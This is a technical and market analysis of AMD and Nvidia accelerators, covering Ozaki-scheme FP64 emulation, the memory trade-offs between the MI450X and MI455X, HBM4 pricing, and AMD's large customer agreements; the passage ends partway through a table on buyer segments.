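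Nvidia also still supports native FP64. In June, NVIDIA (2026) promoted scientific Rubin racks with up to 144 GPUs and 5 petaFLOPS of native FP64, or about 35 teraFLOPS per GPU. Its H100 from 2022 had about the same native FP64 speed, while AI arithmetic has become many times faster since then.

### How emulation works

Emulation uses the same idea as long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 on a calculator that accepts only two-digit numbers, one can split 1,234 into 12 and 34, and 5,678 into 56 and 78. The four small products are 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Shifting each by the right number of places and adding them gives the exact answer, 7,006,652.

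The Ozaki scheme, named after one of its inventors, does this for whole matrices:

1. For every row of the first matrix and every column of the second, the program finds the largest number and lines up all the others with it. Each number becomes a long integer.
2. It cuts every integer into 8-bit slices. The 53 significant bits of an FP64 number fit into seven.
3. The accelerator's fast AI circuits multiply the matrices of slices with each other. These are small integers, so the circuits can add up their products without any rounding.
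4. The program shifts the results into place, adds them and converts the total back to FP64.

Splitting each number into seven slices makes 49 pairs to multiply, but 21 of the products are too small to affect the answer, so the program does 28 low-precision matrix multiplications instead of one in FP64. Earlier versions used one bit of each slice to store a sign and needed eight slices. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia's software avoids this and saves 22% of the work.

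A second version of the scheme uses remainders instead of slices. To multiply 23 by 34, a program could divide each number by 7, 11 and 13 and keep the remainders, which are 2, 1 and 10 for 23 and 6, 1 and 8 for 34. Multiplying the matching pairs and taking remainders again gives 5, 1 and 2. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with these remainders is 782, the product of 23 and 34. Each divisor needs only one matrix multiplication. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that FP64 accuracy takes 15 or 16 divisors close to 256, so this version does about half as many multiplications as slicing.

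### Speed and memory

Splitting the numbers and reassembling the results takes time, which the program recovers only if it uses each converted number often. When it multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, it uses each number in 4,096 multiplications, so conversion adds little to the total time, but with small matrices conversion takes up most of the time.

Świrydowicz and the paper's five co-authors all work for AMD. They tested the remainder version on one AMD chip and two Nvidia chips, using an open-source program from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. The table gives their results in teraFLOPS. The MI355X and B200 results used 16 divisors and 8-bit integers, while the GB300 results used 12 divisors and FP8.

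| Rows and columns | MI355X native | MI355X emulated | B200 native | B200 emulated | GB300 native | GB300 emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38.3 | 6.7 | 27.1 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 4,096 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 35.2 | 73.8 | 1.1 | 30.8 |
| 16,384 | 69.1 | 123.9 | 35.9 | 131.1 | 1.1 | 63.8 |
| 32,768 | 66.3 | 134.4 | 36.1 | 126.6 | 1.1 | 74.2 |

Emulation doubled the speed of AMD's MI355X on the largest matrices but made it almost six times slower on the smallest in the table. It made the GB300 up to 67 times faster, mostly because that chip's native FP64 is slow. When a matrix was just larger than the blocks the hardware handles efficiently, emulation on the MI355X could lose more than 25% of its speed, while native multiplication lost less than 5%.

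Memory use is a more serious drawback. Two 40,960 × 40,960 matrices and their product take up about 37.5 GB. Emulation with 16 divisors needed another 83 GB for intermediate results, and the B200 ran out of memory at this size. Scientists often size simulations to fill the available memory, so with emulation they might have to shrink the problem or move data in pieces.

In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026), who directs RIKEN's supercomputing center, estimates the ceiling for emulation by dividing a chip's FP8 peak by 37, the number of FP8 multiplications needed with 12 divisors. This gives 473 teraFLOPS for Rubin, so Nvidia's advertised 200 teraFLOPS is 42% of the ceiling. The same formula gives about 540 teraFLOPS for the MI455X, which has an FP8 peak of 20 petaFLOPS, and 42% of that is about 230. AMD's AI chip might come close to the MI430X's 288 teraFLOPS, but only for large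 dense matrices. The case for a separate scientific chip depends on the other calculations in a simulation.

### Accuracy

Emulation loses the most accuracy when a matrix contains numbers of very different magnitudes. Each FP64 number has its own exponent, but emulation aligns every number in a row to the largest one, so the smaller ones can lose their last bits.

Świrydowicz and colleagues tested this by multiplying each column of one matrix by a random power of two and dividing the matching row of the other by the same power, which leaves the exact product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same result every time. The emulated result became less accurate even with moderate scaling, and it was clearly wrong once the powers ranged from about 2^−34 to 2^34. Few real programs are likely to need that total range of 2^68. But a program that put pressures around 100,000 and chemical concentrations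 around a billionth in the same matrix would have a range of about 2^47, comparable to the moderate scaling that reduced accuracy in the test.

However, the researchers used a fixed number of divisors. Nvidia's library has a safeguard, which Schwarz and colleagues call Automatic Dynamic Precision. It examines the exponents before multiplying, works out how many slices the data needs, and switches to native FP64 if emulation would be unsafe or slow. These checks add less than 10% to the running time. AMD's test therefore identifies data for which Nvidia's library would need more slices or fall back on native FP64 hardware, but it doesn't show that the library would return a wrong answer. Rubin has much less native FP64 hardware than the MI430X.

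The AMD researchers found no accuracy problem on ordinary matrices. With enough divisors, emulation agreed closely with native FP64 even for matrices that greatly magnify small errors. Emulation also gave bit-identical results on all three GPUs, which native FP64 did not. This helps a laboratory reproduce an old result on a new machine.

Nvidia's Dan Ernst defended the method in January, saying "it's still FP64", according to TechBriefly (2026). That fairly describes its usual accuracy, but the software departs from the floating-point standard in minor ways, such as treating negative zero as ordinary zero. AMD's Nicholas Malaya, a co-author of the November study, doubted that good benchmark results would carry over to physical simulations, Dataconomy reports. Independent evidence may come from Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*, a project testing when Nvidia's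 method is safe and when it is too slow.

### Calculations other than dense matrix multiplication

Matsuoka makes the boldest case for emulation. On Nvidia's B300, the GPU in GB300 systems, native FP64 is too slow to keep up even with memory. Updating a cell from its neighbors could run at 4 teraFLOPS if memory were the only limit, but the FP64 circuits limit it to about 1.3. Matsuoka proposes turning such calculations into FP8 matrix operations as well, and argues that most matrix-based simulation work would then no longer require native FP64 hardware.

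The main objection came from Nvidia engineers. In *The Missing Fourth Term for the Emulation Tensor Memory Equilibrium (TME) Model*, Bayraktar, Gunnels and Caday (2026) point out that Matsuoka had left out the work of converting the inputs. Converting each FP64 number to 15 remainders takes about 240 integer instructions. On the B300, emulation can't match native FP64 unless the program does at least 0.56 operations per byte.

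| Calculation on the B300 | Speedup Matsuoka claimed | Upper limit with conversion included |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix times a list of numbers | 1.2 times | 0.30 times |
| Updating a cell from its six neighbors | 3.1 times | 1.8 times |
| Large dense matrix multiplication | 104 times | Not affected |

A result below 1 means that emulation is slower than native FP64. The faster the native hardware, the less useful emulation becomes. With the B200's 40 teraFLOPS and the same integer speed, the threshold would rise from 0.56 operations per byte to 16. Rubin's 33 teraFLOPS is much closer to the B200's figure than to the B300's, so most simulation code would probably run faster on Rubin's native circuits too.

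Matsuoka added the missing conversion overhead to the model and now assigns sparse matrices to native FP64 until someone finds a more efficient conversion. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), a companion paper, tries to reduce that overhead for dense matrices. Matsuoka also concedes that emulation has a limit for the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which breaks a field such as a fluid's velocity into waves. On the B300, an emulated transform on a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 points would take an estimated 63 to 87 milliseconds, compared with 12.9 if memory were the only limit.

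Researchers at AMD and Nvidia thus largely agree on where emulation works, but they disagree more about how much of scientific computing consists of large dense matrix multiplications.

### AMD's study of 47 workloads

Świrydowicz and colleagues ran 47 configurations of 11 applications and benchmarks on the MI350X and MI355X, covering subjects including nuclear reactors, heat flow, fluids and molecular dynamics. They measured the FP64 speed of 131 routines in these programs and the number of operations each performed per byte read from memory. This indicates whether faster arithmetic or faster memory would help each routine more.

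Most of the routines were limited by memory, but the researchers argue that cutting FP64 hardware would shift the bottleneck to arithmetic. The MI355X can do about 10 FP64 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, compared with 1.5 for Rubin and 0.21 for the MI455X. The researchers estimate that of the 131 routines limited by memory on the MI355X, about 50 would be limited by arithmetic on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X.

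This is strong evidence that the MI455X is a poor general-purpose scientific chip, but weaker evidence against Rubin. Up to about 80 of the 131 routines would still be limited by memory on Rubin, and the MI430X is only 6% faster on those. The count also weights every routine equally, regardless of how long it runs.

Ten of the 11 programs did not depend mainly on dense matrix multiplication. The researchers conclude that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing, but this share depends heavily on which programs they chose. One of the 11, BabelStream, only measures memory bandwidth, and none calculates the behavior of electrons in materials, a field that relies heavily on dense matrix multiplication.

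Nvidia's best example comes from that field. Quantum Espresso, a widely used materials program, ran 1.5 times as fast from start to finish with automatic emulation. With only 39 bits of precision it ran nearly three times as fast, and its results still agreed to 12 significant digits. Emulation speeds up only the matrix multiplications, so for a gain of nearly three times, they must have taken up almost two-thirds or more of the original running time. Nvidia ran the test on an RTX PRO 6000, a card with very little native FP64, which makes emulation look better than it would on Rubin. For matrix multiplication alone, Schwarz and colleagues measured a gain of up to 13.2 times on that card, compared with 2.3 on a GB200.

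A laboratory that mostly studies electrons in materials could reasonably choose Rubin, while one that runs many kinds of simulation has more reason to want the MI430X. Neither company has published a comparison that weights each program by the hours it uses on a large supercomputer, which would be more informative than a count of applications. The AMD researchers plan to test their projections on the MI430X in 2027.

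### Sovereign AI

On-premises AI runs on computers at the user's own site, whereas sovereign AI runs on computers that a state or its institutions control. A bank that runs a chatbot on its own server has on-premises AI, but no state controls it. A ministry that uses a national computing center 500 kilometers away has sovereign AI that isn't on its premises.

Control can also be partial. LUMI-AI, a supercomputer planned for Finland, will belong to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the European Union's supercomputing partnership. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, the French state owns its builder, Bull, and the interconnect and cooling are European. European institutions will decide who uses the machine and under what law. But the accelerators are American, so these institutions will depend on an American company,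 and on American export policy, for replacements and the next generation of chips.

AMD argues that open software reduces this dependence. A center can inspect and change AMD's ROCm software, and moving to another supplier may be easier. But open software doesn't help anyone manufacture the chip, and it isn't specific to the MI430X, since the MI455X runs ROCm too.

None of this requires FP64. AMD's technical reason for combining sovereign AI with simulation is that future AI models will learn from simulated data, and inaccurate simulations would produce inaccurate models. This makes sense for a surrogate model, which learns to imitate a slow simulation and gives quick approximate answers, but it has little to do with a national language model that learns from text. Even then, one machine could run the simulation and another could train the surrogate, though using a single machine avoids moving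 very large amounts of data.

The commercial reason is probably stronger. Governments often buy large computers through public research centers, which have to serve physicists as well as AI companies. Such a center might choose between 1,000 MI430Xs and an equal mix of MI430Xs and MI455Xs.

| | 1,000 MI430Xs | 500 MI430Xs and 500 MI455Xs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP64 | 288 petaFLOPS | 147 petaFLOPS |
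| Peak FP4 | 9.2 exaFLOPS | 24.8 exaFLOPS |
| Memory | 432 TB | 432 TB |

The uniform machine has twice the FP64, and every chip can go to whichever group needs it that week. The mixed machine has 2.7 times the FP4, so it would be better for a center with a steady demand for AI training. For inference with few simultaneous users, the two chips should be about equally fast as long as the model fits on one of them, because they read memory at the same speed. A model that needs dozens of GPUs at once would run better on the MI455X, whose links are faster and reach all 72 GPUs in a rack.

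The pairing therefore suits certain public institutions better than it suits sovereign AI projects in general, some of which have chosen Helios racks instead.

### The four supercomputers

Four systems, all for public research, are planned to use the MI430X. One of them, Discovery at Oak Ridge, is due in 2028 as part of the Genesis Mission, a US government program for AI and science. AMD says Discovery will use HPE's Cray GX5000 platform. Matsuoka writes that the Genesis Mission has named Ozaki emulation as its fallback for accurate science on AI hardware, so the US Department of Energy is not relying on native FP64 alone.

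The department has also chosen Rubin for Doudna, the next flagship computer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to NVIDIA. Los Alamos National Laboratory and Germany's Leibniz Supercomputing Centre will also use Rubin. These centers run demanding simulations, so their choices are evidence against the idea that science needs a chip like the MI430X. But they may have given more weight to software, price or delivery dates than to FP64.

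Alice Recoque, in France, is the largest of the four for which AMD has given a speed. AMD expects it to exceed one exaFLOPS on HPL. At the projected 190 teraFLOPS per MI430X, that would take at least 5,300 of them, and probably more because large systems lose some speed in communication. The national computing agency GENCI is a partner in the project, and the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, will operate the machine. Peddie notes that Herder will go to HLRS, the supercomputing center in Stuttgart.

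The newest order is LUMI-AI, whose contract EuroHPC and Bull announced on 31 August 2026. The machine will go to a new data center in Kajaani belonging to CSC, Finland's national computing center. Helenius (2026), in *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*, puts deployment in the second half of 2027. Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland will jointly host it and pay half the cost, and EuroHPC will pay the rest.

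LUMI-AI nearly matches AMD's description of the MI430X's market. It will serve startups and other companies as well as academic researchers, and will run both AI and large simulations. Although the MI430X is AMD's scientific chip, CSC expects LUMI-AI to have ten times the AI capacity of the present LUMI supercomputer but not quite twice its capacity for traditional computing.

The contract is worth €387.8 million, the only public price connected with the MI430X. It covers the purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance of a system that also includes CPUs, IBM storage, networking equipment and additional computing resources. It doesn't state the number of accelerators, so Peddie concludes that nobody can work out a price per GPU from it.

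The present LUMI reaches about 380 petaFLOPS on HPL. If "nearly double" refers to that benchmark, LUMI-AI would need somewhat fewer than 4,000 MI430Xs at 190 teraFLOPS each. Dividing the contract's value by 4,000 gives a rough cost of about €97,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the system. If this estimate is right, the MI430X itself must cost less than that, but the contract doesn't show how much less.

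## Memory capacity and the MI450X

On 12 November 2026, AMD added the MI450X, a second accelerator for the Helios rack. It has 288 GB of memory, compared with 432 GB on the MI455X, but AMD lists the same compute, links and memory bandwidth for both. The effect of the smaller capacity depends on what a buyer needs to keep in memory.

### Weights and the key-value cache

During inference, a model's weights take up the same amount of memory however many people use it. Most of the remaining memory goes to the key-value cache, which stores the text of each user's conversation in a form the model can use.

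In each layer, a language model turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to calculate a weight for each one, then adds up their values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the GPU keeps them in memory instead of recalculating them for every new token.

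The cache therefore grows with the length of the text and the number of users. If a model has 50 layers, and each key and value consists of 1,000 one-byte numbers, a token takes up 2 × 1,000 × 50 = 100,000 bytes, or 100 KB. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs 0.8 GB, and a 100,000-token document needs 10 GB. The examples below assume these sizes. Real models vary a lot, and some, including DeepSeek's, compress their keys and values to save memory.

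Memory capacity limits how many conversations fit on the GPU, and bandwidth limits how quickly each one gets its next token. At 23.3 terabytes per second, reading the MI450X's 288 GB takes 12.4 milliseconds, and reading the MI455X's 432 GB takes 18.5. If every new token required reading everything in memory, each user would get at most 81 tokens per second from a full MI450X and 54 from a full MI455X. The full MI455X would be serving more users or longer texts, though, and with the same load it would be as fast as the MI450X.

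### Eight stacks instead of twelve

The MI455X and MI450X both use 36 GB HBM4 stacks, each made of 12 memory dies of 3 GB. According to Peddie, the MI455X has 12 stacks and the MI450X has eight. Peddie also reports that AMD's product page gives no price or availability date for the MI450X.

| | MI455X | MI450X | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 432 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM4 stacks | 12 | 8 | 8 |
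| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per stack | 1.9 TB/s | 2.9 TB/s | 2.75 TB/s |
| Speed per data connection | 7.6 Gb/s | 11.4 Gb/s | 10.7 Gb/s |
| Memory in a 72-GPU rack | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB |

The MI450X has a third fewer memory stacks than the MI455X but the same total bandwidth, so each stack has to run 50% faster. Neither Peddie nor ServerNews explains how AMD achieves this. That speed is possible within the HBM4 generation, for which ServeTheHome lists a maximum of 13 gigabits per second per connection. But it is faster than Rubin's memory, and memory makers at first had trouble reaching Rubin's speed. The MI455X's two cache dies have six memory controllers each, so the MI450X presumably uses four on each die and runs them faster.

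If AMD ran the MI450X's eight memory stacks at the same speed per stack as the MI455X's, the chip would have 15.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Token generation limited by memory bandwidth would then be a third slower than on the MI455X, so buyers should ask for a measured figure before treating the two chips as equally fast.

The MI450X's 288 GB is a normal amount for a large accelerator. StorageReview gives the same capacity for Nvidia's Rubin and older B300 and for AMD's MI355X. An operator who has already worked out how to divide a model among 288 GB GPUs could probably keep much the same arrangement. But the MI450X lacks the 50% memory lead over Nvidia that probably helped the MI455X in the October test on DeepSeek-R1, so AMD's 30% advantage in that test may not apply to it.

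### A model with a trillion parameters

A trillion parameters in MXFP4, at 4.25 bits each, take up about 531 GB. They fit on two accelerators of either kind, but not on one.

| | Two MI450Xs | Two MI455Xs | Three MI450Xs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 576 GB | 864 GB | 864 GB |
| Left after the weights | 45 GB | 333 GB | 333 GB |
| Conversations of 8,000 tokens | 55 | 415 | 415 |
| Documents of 100,000 tokens | 4 | 33 | 33 |
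| Texts of a million tokens | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The MI455X has 1.5 times the memory of the MI450X, but two MI455Xs have 7.4 times as much room for context as two MI450Xs because the weights take up 531 GB on either pair. In practice the ratio would be higher, since the software also needs space for intermediate results. If it reserved 10 GB on each GPU, two MI450Xs would have 25 GB left for context and two MI455Xs would have 313 GB.

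Total output would differ by less, about fivefold, because the MI455Xs would have more context to read at each step. If every 8,000-token slot were full and each step read everything in memory, two MI450Xs would produce at most about 4,400 tokens per second and two MI455Xs at most about 22,000.

Three MI450Xs have the same amount of memory as two MI455Xs, with 50% more bandwidth and arithmetic throughput. But splitting a model three ways is awkward because its matrix sizes and number of experts are usually multiples of large powers of two, so a buyer might use four instead.

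Peddie writes that workloads above 288 GB need the MI455X. That is true only if each copy of the model has to fit on one GPU, as DeepSeek-R1's 356 GB does on an MI455X. Helios exists to spread models over many GPUs, and the more of them share one copy of the weights, the less the MI450X's smaller memory matters:

| GPUs sharing one copy | Left per MI450X | Left per MI455X | MI455X advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
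| 2 | 22 GB | 166 GB | 7.4 times |
| 8 | 222 GB | 366 GB | 1.65 times |
| 72 | 281 GB | 425 GB | 1.51 times |

Software often keeps a separate copy of some non-expert weights on each GPU, so the actual figures would be slightly lower. With the model spread over the whole rack, the MI450X still has about two-thirds of the MI455X's room for context. That could be plenty for short questions, but a service that handles whole code repositories or many long-running agents could easily fill it.

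When a user pauses, operators can also move that user's cache to the CPU's memory. AMD rates the link between each MI455X and its CPU at 256 GB per second for both directions combined, or about 128 GB per second each way. Two GPUs could bring back the 10 GB cache of a 100,000-token document in about 40 milliseconds. This only helps with idle conversations, because the GPU has to read an active conversation's cache for every token.

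Small models can also use the MI455X's extra memory. AMD lets an operator divide the chip into as many as eight isolated parts with 54 GB each. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 37 GB in MXFP4, so eight copies would fit, one in each part. An eighth of an MI450X would have only 36 GB, about 1 GB too little for a copy.

### Two versions for the same buyer

AMD's January products differed from one another in the buildings they suited or the kind of arithmetic they did well, whereas the MI450X and MI455X go into the same rack, run the same software and appeal to the same kind of buyer. The choice between these two depends on the AI model, the length of the texts it processes and the number of users, all of which can change within months.

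One company could reasonably buy both MI450Xs and MI455Xs. Large services often handle a request in two stages on separate groups of GPUs. The first group processes the whole prompt at once. Each weight it reads serves thousands of tokens, so its speed is usually limited by arithmetic, and it holds each user's cache only until the cache has been sent to the second group. The second group produces the answer one token at a time and has to keep the cache until the answer is complete. MI450Xs would suit the first group and MI455Xs the second, although AMD would have to make the MI450X cheap enough to justify managing two kinds of rack.

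SemiAnalysis made a related argument in June 2025, when AMD's MI355X had 288 GB of memory and Nvidia's B200 had 180 GB. It said extra memory was a critical advantage on a single server, but mattered less once operators spread experts over many servers and processed prompts separately, when bandwidth was "far more important". The MI450X fits that view well, since it has less capacity but, on paper, keeps all the bandwidth.

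### AMD's reasons

AMD presents the MI450X as a way to match memory to the job. According to ServerNews, AMD says that workloads that fit on it can meet their output and response-time targets at a lower operating cost. AMD recommends the MI455X for larger models, longer contexts and more simultaneous requests. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data-center GPU business, also described the wider range as a way to fit products to workloads, Peddie reports.

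Peddie says the MI450X "trades capacity for cost", with a lower purchase price. This is likely, but it is Peddie's interpretation. AMD's claim, as ServerNews reports it, is about running costs. Removing four stacks probably saves little electricity. It reduces standby power, but moving the same amount of data every second still takes energy, and the rest of the rack is unchanged.

### What analysts expect of HBM4

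Analysts also give memory's price and scarcity as reasons for making accelerators with less of it. Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reports that the market research firm TrendForce forecast on 18 November that the average price of HBM would rise from $1.67 per gigabit to $3.70 in 2027, and that HBM4 would cost $3 to $5.50. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory, and the production lines that stack it are expanding slowly. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027 as AI demand and supply*, also expected prices to more than double. Han's sources in the memory industry cited demand for Nvidia's Rubin, the higher production cost of HBM4 and long-term contracts that tie up supply.

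At TrendForce's prices, the MI455X's 3,456 gigabits of memory would cost about $10,400 to $19,000, and the MI450X's 2,304 would cost $6,900 to $12,700. The MI450X would therefore save $3,500 to $6,300 per GPU, or $250,000 to $460,000 per rack. The rack saving is 5% to 9% of the $5 million to $5.5 million list price that NAND Research reported for a Helios rack. AMD's contract prices are not public, and AMD could reduce the rack's price by more or less than it saves.

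Matching the memory of two MI455Xs takes three MI450Xs, so for a buyer who mainly needs memory, each MI450X would have to cost a third less, including its share of the rack. A saving of 5% to 9% makes sense only for a buyer who would not use the MI455X's extra memory.

The saving also rests on the assumption that both chips' stacks cost the same per gigabit. Faster stacks are harder to make and may cost more. If the MI450X's stacks cost 50% more per gigabit, the saving would disappear.

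Scarcity may be a stronger reason than price. The 864 stacks in one MI455X rack would supply one and a half MI450X racks, so if memory limits how many GPUs AMD can build, it could sell 50% more of them. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports TrendForce's view that chip designers are considering less HBM per chip to lower costs and stretch a limited supply, not because demand for AI has weakened. TrendForce expects the shortage to last through 2027. The article doesn't name AMD.

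TrendForce expects these companies to look first at shorter stacks, with eight memory dies instead of 12. AMD could also have reached 288 GB with 12 of these 24 GB stacks, running at the MI455X's less demanding speed. Each GPU would still have had 96 memory dies. But every stack also needs a base die, and TrendForce estimates that shorter stacks cost 10% to 20% more per gigabyte for that reason. AMD's eight taller stacks save four base dies per GPU and leave fewer stacks to attach, but they have to run faster.

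That speed weakens the argument that a memory shortage led AMD to make the MI450X. A reader's comment on ServeTheHome's article pointed out that the MI455X can use stacks too slow for Rubin. The MI450X, however, needs stacks even faster than Rubin's. It lets AMD build more accelerators if every kind of memory is short. But if the shortage is mainly of the fastest stacks, AMD would compete with Nvidia for them, and the MI455X would be easier to supply. A shortage is therefore a plausible but unproven reason for the MI450X, especially since Su had said in May that AMD had enough memory supply to exceed its targets.

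### The MI450 names

AMD used "MI450" for more than a year before it announced the MI450X, and the names overlap.

| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| MI400 Series | The whole family, including the scientific MI430X |
| MI450 Series | AMD's name, mainly for investors, for the generation of AI chips used in Helios |
| MI455X | The 432 GB product that AMD launched in July 2026 |
| MI450X | Since November 2026, the 288 GB product |

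In November 2025, AMD also used "MI450" for its most advanced AI accelerator, HotHardware reported. Some early press reports added an X. A Wccftech article on rumored specifications calls the chip the MI450X and gives it up to 432 GB of memory, which matches the MI455X that AMD later launched. The memory figure is therefore the quickest way to tell which chip an older article is about.

In its results for the first quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) reported growing interest in the "MI450 Series" and said a "custom AMD Instinct MI450-based GPU" would power the first gigawatt of Meta's planned deployment. AMD published these results six months before it announced the 288 GB product, so "MI450-based" indicates the generation of Meta's chip but not its memory capacity.

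## Orders, deliveries and the limits of the segments

A market segment is a group of buyers with similar needs that differ from those of other buyers. In January AMD named a segment for each of its three accelerators, and in November the MI450X split the segment for very large AI installations. By December 2026 AMD had announced enough orders to compare these segments with actual buyers.

### Different needs and different prices

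A company may sell several versions of a product because its customers need different things. Even if the MI430X and MI455X cost the same, a laboratory that simulates reactors would choose the MI430X, and a chatbot company would choose the MI455X.

A company may also sell several versions of an accelerator so that it can charge different prices. Suppose an accelerator costs $20,000 to make, and one buyer would pay up to $50,000 for it and another up to $35,000 (all invented figures). With a single version, the company earns $30,000 whether it sells one at $50,000 or two at $35,000. But suppose the second buyer doesn't need all the memory, and removing some cuts the cost to $16,000. The company could then sell that version to the second buyer for $35,000 and the full version to the first for $50,000, earning $49,000. This only works if the first buyer needs the extra memory, since otherwise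 both would buy the cheaper version.

At the same price, nearly everyone would prefer the MI455X for its extra 144 GB of memory. At TrendForce's memory prices, the MI450X should cost AMD about $3,500 to $6,300 less to make. If AMD sells it for about that much less, it is passing on the saving, but if the gap is $15,000, it is mostly separating buyers by what they will pay. AMD has published neither price, so either is possible.

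If AMD's segments match real groups of buyers, those who fit a segment's description should mostly choose the product designed for it, stay with that product when a neighboring one becomes slightly cheaper, and want something similar in the next generation. So far the only evidence is about what buyers chose, and it is one-sided because AMD announces the deals it wins and most of the named buyers are very large.

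### The gigawatt agreements

Three AI companies have made agreements with AMD that are measured in gigawatts.

| Buyer | Announced | Size | Chips specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW over several generations | MI450 series for the first gigawatt |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 GW over several generations | A custom chip based on the MI450 architecture for the first gigawatt |
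| Anthropic | 22 July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | MI455X in Helios racks |

The agreements total up to 14 gigawatts, but they specify MI450-generation chips for only 4 gigawatts. The rest depends partly on products that AMD has not yet launched.

Cloud companies are also buying. Oracle plans to install tens of thousands of MI450-series GPUs from 2026, according to Wccftech. Shan and colleagues report that Microsoft skipped AMD's two previous accelerators because an earlier one had unreliable memory and poor software, but has now ordered Helios racks. They believe OpenAI will be the main user of these racks. If so, adding Microsoft's order to OpenAI's 6 gigawatts could count the same machines twice.

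An order in gigawatts specifies how much power the equipment will draw but not how many chips it will include. At 245 kilowatts per Helios rack, one gigawatt would run about 4,100 racks, or 294,000 accelerators. If the gigawatt also has to cover cooling and electrical losses that add 20%, the number falls to about 245,000. On the AMD call in May, Lisa Su said that CPUs would take up a growing share of each gigawatt, which would leave power for fewer accelerators. Later accelerators will probably use more power each, so a gigawatt would run fewer of them, but they would do more work in total.

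AI companies plan by power capacity because electricity is often what limits them. A company can sign for a site with a fixed power supply years before it knows which chips will go there. Estimates of AMD's sales based on power capacity can therefore be far off.

The agreements with OpenAI and Meta also include AMD shares. OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million shares for a cent each, in stages, as it buys more computing power and AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, which would make the whole package worth $96 billion. Shan and colleagues calculate that such a package could return about 105% of what OpenAI and Meta spend, so AMD would in effect be giving the racks away. That is the best outcome for the buyers, who get much less if the share price stays well below $600. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost either way because their stakes shrink.

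AMD has also invested directly in its customers, committing $5 billion to Anthropic and buying $1 billion of Meta's shares, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*.

These terms make the orders weaker evidence that Helios fits the buyers' needs better than Nvidia's racks do, since a large enough discount can make up for a worse fit. They also show that AMD can charge different prices for the same chips. OpenAI and a small cloud company may install identical racks, but OpenAI could end up paying far less.

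### Meta's custom chip

Meta is large enough to belong in the MI455X's segment, but most of its orders are for a smaller chip, according to Shan and colleagues. That chip has four compute dies instead of the MI455X's eight, and six memory stacks instead of 12. Each stack has eight 3 GB layers instead of 12, for a total of 144 GB, a third of the MI455X's memory.

Meta wants this chip for recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that each user sees. These systems look up stored information about the user and thousands of candidate items, then score the candidates. CPUs do most of the work of fetching and preparing the data, and halving the GPU provides more CPU capacity for each unit of GPU computing. Nvidia made a special version of an earlier rack for Meta with the same aim, so the need is not specific to AMD's design.

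Meta's version of the rack also has six network switches instead of the 12 in a standard Helios, and each runs at half the usual speed, so the rack has a quarter of the switching capacity. This would hurt the performance of a large language model spread over many GPUs. Shan and colleagues say that TBD Lab, the Meta group that develops such models, has no interest in the custom chip and would prefer Nvidia's Rubin. The recommendation teams chose the design before TBD Lab existed. Shan and colleagues expect AMD to lose a lot of business at Meta because of this choice unless it can sell TBD Lab the full MI455X.

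AMD describes the chip more favorably, as a joint design for Meta's "next generation AI workloads". The two accounts can both be true, since a chip can work well for recommendations and poorly for language models. Two teams at Meta need different accelerators, so classifying the company as a single "hyperscale" buyer is little help in predicting which one it will order.

### Enterprise and sovereign buyers of Helios

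A plan involving Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), a large Indian IT services company, also departs from AMD's January segments. AMD said in its first-quarter results that the two companies were developing Helios-based systems for enterprise AI and sovereign AI in India. The plan uses MI455X racks for both, whereas the January scheme intended the MI440X for enterprises and the MI430X for sovereign programs.

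TCS would probably combine the demand of many customers. A bank that needs eight accelerators has no use for a 72-GPU rack, but a company that serves 50 such banks could fill several. The banks would then be enterprise users of AI but would not buy accelerators themselves. As for the sovereign part, Helios can run in an Indian data center as well as in an American one. AMD has announced this as a joint development rather than an order, so it is evidence of what the companies think would sell.

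HUMAIN, an AI company controlled by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is a stronger case because AMD named it in July among the companies choosing Helios. This state-backed buyer picked AMD's commercial AI product over the MI430X, the chip AMD recommends for sovereign AI. The four supercomputers that will use the MI430X are also public projects, but they have to run scientific simulations.

AMD's July list also includes three smaller cloud companies, TensorWave, Vultr and Cirrascale. Companies can buy Helios on a much smaller scale than OpenAI. Four racks would hold 288 accelerators, use about a megawatt and cost $20 million to $22 million at the list price that NAND Research reported. That is a large investment for a small company but an ordinary one for a cloud business, which can rent the accelerators out in small groups. Some of its customers will be businesses that AMD intended the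 MI440X for.

AMD had expected this in February, when it said that the "vast majority" of its MI450 business would be rack-scale, but it gave no percentage. Call Sheet Daily's *AMD Q4’25 Conference Call Notes* also records the phrase.

### Size, location and workload

Each of these characteristics predicts some of the orders.

| Proposed rule | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The largest buyers choose the MI455X in Helios | OpenAI, Anthropic | Meta's custom chip, the small cloud companies |
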